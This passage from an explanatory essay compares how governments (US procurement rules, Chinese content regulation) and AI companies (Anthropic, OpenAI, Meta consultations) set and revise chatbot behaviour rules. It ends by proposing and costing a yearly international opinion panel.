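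The order does not cover private use and says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private marketplace. But a company might prefer to sell one version of its model to everyone, and the government's purchasing rules could then affect ordinary users too.

The wording has changed several times since. In December 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memo that repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". It requires agencies to put the principles into new contracts and give staff a way to report violations. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

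The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then drafted its own contract clause. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2026) noted that an early draft named DEI as a dogma. By June, according to the law firm Venable (2026), the draft referred to "ideological dogmas" and banned embedding partisan judgements through training or system prompts. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that technology companies still objected to parts of the draft, including the "unbiased AI principles".

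The version that took effect on 19 October mostly dropped that term and the ban on partisan judgements (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that models respond accurately and objectively, but the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. A day later, the Pentagon issued a memo saying that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, though buyers can adapt the contract language to the risk (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

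American agencies may also ask vendors whether they have changed a model to comply with another government's rules. China's rules, which took effect in August 2023, go much further than the American order because they cover services offered to the public. According to the law firm Sidley's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), providers must "adhere to the core socialist values", respect social morality, and not produce content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system.

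Chinese authorities actively enforce their rules on AI content. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported in September that a national campaign had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and dealt with over 2,400 websites and apps. Its targets included false information, impersonation and harm to minors. The regulator said Doubao, Qwen and other chatbot services had tightened their review of training material and outputs. Officials in Beijing told platforms to improve detection of new variants of banned material, so platforms have to keep their filters current.

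China has also widened its requirements. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that rules from March 2026 require ethics committees for AI work that may pose ethical risks, and outside expert review for some high-risk work. Rules on AI services that imitate people took effect on 15 July, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026) described the draft as a significant move beyond controlling content, towards preventing addiction and psychological harm. Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* explains that the draft also called for training data in line with socialist core values and traditional Chinese culture.

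China therefore already has something like a fixed core with a revisable outer layer. The state sets the core values, and regulators add rules as new products and harms appear. This core protects the political system as well as individuals, so a fixed core does not necessarily protect minorities or dissenters. Its terms are also broad enough that their application can change without amendment. The duty to respect social morality does not specify how a company should answer the 25-year-old, and regulators could interpret it more strictly or loosely from year to year.

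## What happens when the public is asked to set the rules?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each asked members of the public how AI systems should behave. The main consultations each involved about 500 to 1,500 people, and some changed a model or a written policy. But a consultation records what people thought at the time, so keeping a guardrail up to date requires repeating it.

### The opinions a model starts with

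Training gives a chatbot's answers a political and cultural slant even if nobody chose one. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues used American opinion surveys to build OpinionQA, a test of how closely a model's answers match those of different groups. Durmus and colleagues built a similar test from international surveys and found that models' answers were closest to opinion in the United States and parts of Europe and South America.

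Those models are long out of date, but later work supports the early evidence that alignment training makes models match real populations less well. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) found this with instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Instruction tuning also makes the model repeat one answer where many would be valid. A different training method improved the variety of answers and the model's ability to follow instructions, so the narrowing isn't inevitable.

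The more recent *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) examined how people want a chatbot to answer, rather than what they believe. It scored five models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, including two versions of GPT-5.2, against criteria that about 1,000 people from 19 countries had written or rated. The models generally met two of the four main criteria for each question. Models that reasoned before answering did better than those that didn't, and an internal version that complied more readily with harmful requests did worst.

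### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a set of principles for judging answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that tested what would happen if the public wrote the constitution. Anthropic ran the experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that promotes public input into AI.

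A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not balance the sample by race. The researchers excluded people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends. Participants voted on proposed rules on Polis, an online platform, and could add their own after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 rules. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant entries, which left 275. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because no constitution could give the model the means to do so.

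Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. The researchers scored each rule by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A rule with 90% support in one group and 85% in the other scores 0.765, enough to pass the cut-off of about 0.72. This method protects a minority from being outvoted. If one group contains four fifths of the participants and all of them support a rule, but only 40% of the smaller group do, the rule has 88% support overall but scores 0.40 and fails. But most rules caused little conflict, and on the median rule one side led by 75 percentage points.

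The researchers set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than bad.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one of which was based on principles from the public. The models did equally well in language and mathematics, but the public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, including age, religion and disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. Anthropic later added one of the public's principles, on access for people with disabilities, to the constitution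 behind its Claude 3 models.

The public's rules did not change the political slant, however. Both models reflected liberal opinion better than conservative opinion, and the public model matched every political group 2 to 3 points less closely than the other model did. Huang and colleagues think the match was weaker because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. Although a representative sample chose the rules, it asked for impartiality, and an impartial model does not reproduce the public's views.

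### Where consensus gives no answer

The scoring method works badly on the subjects where values are changing most. Suppose the two groups were Democrats and Republicans, and the rule was that a chatbot should treat same-sex marriage as valid. Based on Gallup's figures for support, the rule would have scored 0.48 in 2022 (87% and 55%) and would score 0.32 in 2026 (87% and 37%). Republican support would have to reach 83% for the rule to pass. The opposite rule would fail too, so the constitution would not mention the subject. What the model told people about it would then depend on its other training.

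Scores also depend on how many groups the software finds. A rule that 90% of every group supports scores 0.81 with two groups but only 0.59 with five. A later consultation that produced more groups could therefore reject rules that passed in 2023, even if nobody had changed their mind. Anyone repeating the exercise would need to keep the grouping method fixed, or at least calculate the results with both the old and new methods.

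### OpenAI's thousand participants

OpenAI asked people to judge replies instead of rules. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could write in their own language. Each participant ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts, explained the rankings, and rated criteria for a good reply.

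OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience. The 80% figure may overstate how well the written policy matches people's views because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the ranking model had already learned from human preferences. Where the policy was vague, the model may have ranked replies by what people tend to like.

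Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that political content for a broad or unspecified audience was allowed. It rejected more closely tailored political content, which many participants had wanted, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It also put off allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals, so they had no chance to say whether the company had understood them.

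Hitzig and colleagues later released criteria from the same people, and these criteria show how much disagreement a summary can hide. Some participants wanted both sides of the argument on whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, while others wanted a clear, one-sided answer. The full lists average about 15 criteria per prompt. The researchers also made short lists of up to four highly rated criteria that did not conflict.

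In one prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The short list requires the chatbot to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Some parents who would send that message believe the opposite, so a chatbot that met the criterion would contradict them. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the biases of the dominant views among their participants.

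Their scores matched the crowd's combined ranking of two replies about 75% of the time, but predicted an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time.

### Opinions after discussion

Participants in neither experiment heard from experts or debated with one another. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs deliberative polls, in which people read balanced briefings, question experts and talk in small groups. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* lists a Meta forum on generative AI that involved 1,545 people.

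Six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere, took part in a later forum on AI agents in November 2025. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people from nationally representative samples in the United States and India participated, and that academics and civil society groups checked the briefings for balance. Participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks, but in discussion they were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completed an action. They also wanted agents to adapt to local culture by asking users about their norms. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that they preferred this to having the agent guess from a user's location or language. Meta's account does not name any product or policy that changed as a result of the forum.

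Discussion improves people's judgement but makes them less typical of the public. Suppose 40% of parents want a chatbot to answer a 15-year-old's questions about contraception frankly, but the figure rises to 60% among those who spend a weekend discussing it with doctors and other parents. A developer that follows the 60% figure is acting on what parents might think if they had all attended, and most parents will still object. To separate the effect of discussion from other changes in opinion, researchers need a similar group that doesn't take part. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 exercise with such control groups, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered proposals for regulating AI.

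### Has anyone asked the same questions twice?

OpenAI came close to testing whether people's values change. For a follow-up study, 685 of its original participants returned and 297 new people joined. The returning participants saw only prompts they had judged before, but everyone ranked new replies, mostly rewritten versions of the old favourite. Because the replies were different, the study could test the criteria but not whether anybody's values had changed. Showing some of the returning participants the four original replies again would have revealed how often people contradict themselves.

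Meta held community forums every year from 2022 to 2025, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption*. Yearly forums can show a trend only if some questions stay the same. The Stanford lab planned a second industry forum for 2026 with more companies and a broader scope, which may make its results harder to compare with the first.

The Collective Intelligence Project comes closest to repeating the same public consultation over time. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds, held every other month, with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. According to its *Global Dialogues*, each round is meant to include benchmark questions for tracking change. The project has also promised to compare trust in AI across all the rounds. Trust in AI is not a judgement about what a chatbot may say, but Agnew, the project's research director, writes that the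 project already uses people's answers as a standard for testing models. If it asked the same questions about chatbot replies in every round, it could directly measure how outdated guardrails have become.

Even then it could track only broad averages. A round of 1,000 people in 70 countries has about 14 people per country, so each country's results would have a margin of error of about 26 percentage points.

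| Consultation | Who took part | How informed they were | Effect on the rules | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | Instructions and answers to common questions | Experimental model; one principle later used for Claude 3 | One round |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries | No discussion | Some changes to the Model Spec, others refused | Many participants returned, but to judge new replies |
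| Industry forum on agents | 503 people in the US and India | Briefings, experts and small groups | None named by Meta | Second forum planned for 2026 |
| Global Dialogues | Over 6,000 people in 70 countries | Online sessions of 15 to 60 minutes | Used to test models | Seven rounds, with some questions meant to recur |

### What a yearly panel would need

A panel that interviews the same people every year can detect change with far fewer participants than a series of separate surveys. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in a country's support for a rule, at the usual 95% confidence level. If opinion is evenly divided and the developer surveys different people each time, it needs about 1,570 a year. With the same people, it matters only how many change their answers. If a fifth of them do, in either direction, the number who must answer in both years is roughly

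7.84 × (0.20 − 0.05²) / 0.05² ≈ 620

where 7.84 reflects the chosen confidence level and chance of detection.

Some people will drop out. About 69% of OpenAI's participants came back for its follow-up. If the same share return, the developer should start with about 900 people per country and replace those who leave. Some replacements should have just turned 18, because a panel that only grew older would not show how generations differ.

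Surveying twenty countries would therefore require about 18,000 people. Twenty countries are enough to cover several religions, income levels and legal systems, and to show when opinion is moving in opposite directions, though too few to represent the world. OpenAI's sample had about 37 people per country outside the United States, which gives a margin of error of 16 points for each country. If each panel member spent half an hour a year on the survey and earned $15.50 an hour, the lowest rate Huang and colleagues paid the people who rated their models, payments would total about $140,000 a year. Recruitment, translation and staff would probably cost much more, but a large AI company could afford them.

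The panel should judge the same saved replies every year, such as a frank and a cautious answer to our 15-year-old's question. If the developer used the chatbot's latest answers, a change in the ratings might only mean that the chatbot had changed. The developer should also add some new questions each year and let members propose rules, as Polis did, so that unforeseen concerns can come up. Questions need careful translation too, because one that makes sense in one country can confuse people in another, as Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*. Gallup is asking its own AI questions in more than 140 countries this year.

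Repeated interviews may make panel members think about AI more than other people do, so the developer also needs to interview a smaller sample of new people each year for comparison. A random subgroup of the panel could discuss the hardest questions with experts, provided the developer reported the subgroup's answers separately. Rules for teenagers would also require a panel of teenagers and parents.

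With 20 questions in 20 countries, about 20 of the 400 yearly comparisons would seem to show a change by chance. The developer should therefore wait for a second year's results before acting on most apparent changes. A real trend as slow as the one on same-sex marriage would take the panel several years to detect.

### Advice without power

Critics of public consultation argue that most participants know too little to set rules for AI. OpenAI's experience partly supports them, because participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or the risk of emotional dependence. But a lack of expertise is a better reason to brief participants than to exclude them. Doctors can check whether an answer about contraception is accurate, and parents and teenagers can then say how frank it should be.

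Companies also choose the questions. OpenAI selected the prompts and acknowledges that this shaped the feedback. Anthropic let people propose rules, but its researchers and their partners wrote the first 21 and decided which of the public's proposals were relevant. Both companies asked how a chatbot should behave, but neither asked whether it should build more powerful systems at all. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argues that a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. Such an assembly could choose its own questions, but somebody would still have to give its answers legal force.

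Consultation can make a company's rules look democratic while the company keeps all the power. OpenAI's reviewers could reject any proposal, and OpenAI says it is less likely to change rules that rank higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, so the public has the least influence over the most important rules. The rejections may have been right, because people who rank single replies cannot see how a million tailored political messages would affect an election. But participants could not appeal them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of 2025, warns that without other approaches "private defaults become global rules", and that ways to influence companies remain limited.

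A company would give up some power if it committed to act on a panel's results before seeing them. It could promise to adopt any change that most panel members in most countries supported two years running, unless the change would weaken a protected right. An outside body could rule on the exceptions. OpenAI has taken a smaller step by publishing its data and discussing proposals it did not adopt. Even a panel with no formal power would put some pressure on a developer by publishing its results every year, because everyone could see how far the rules had drifted from what people wanted.
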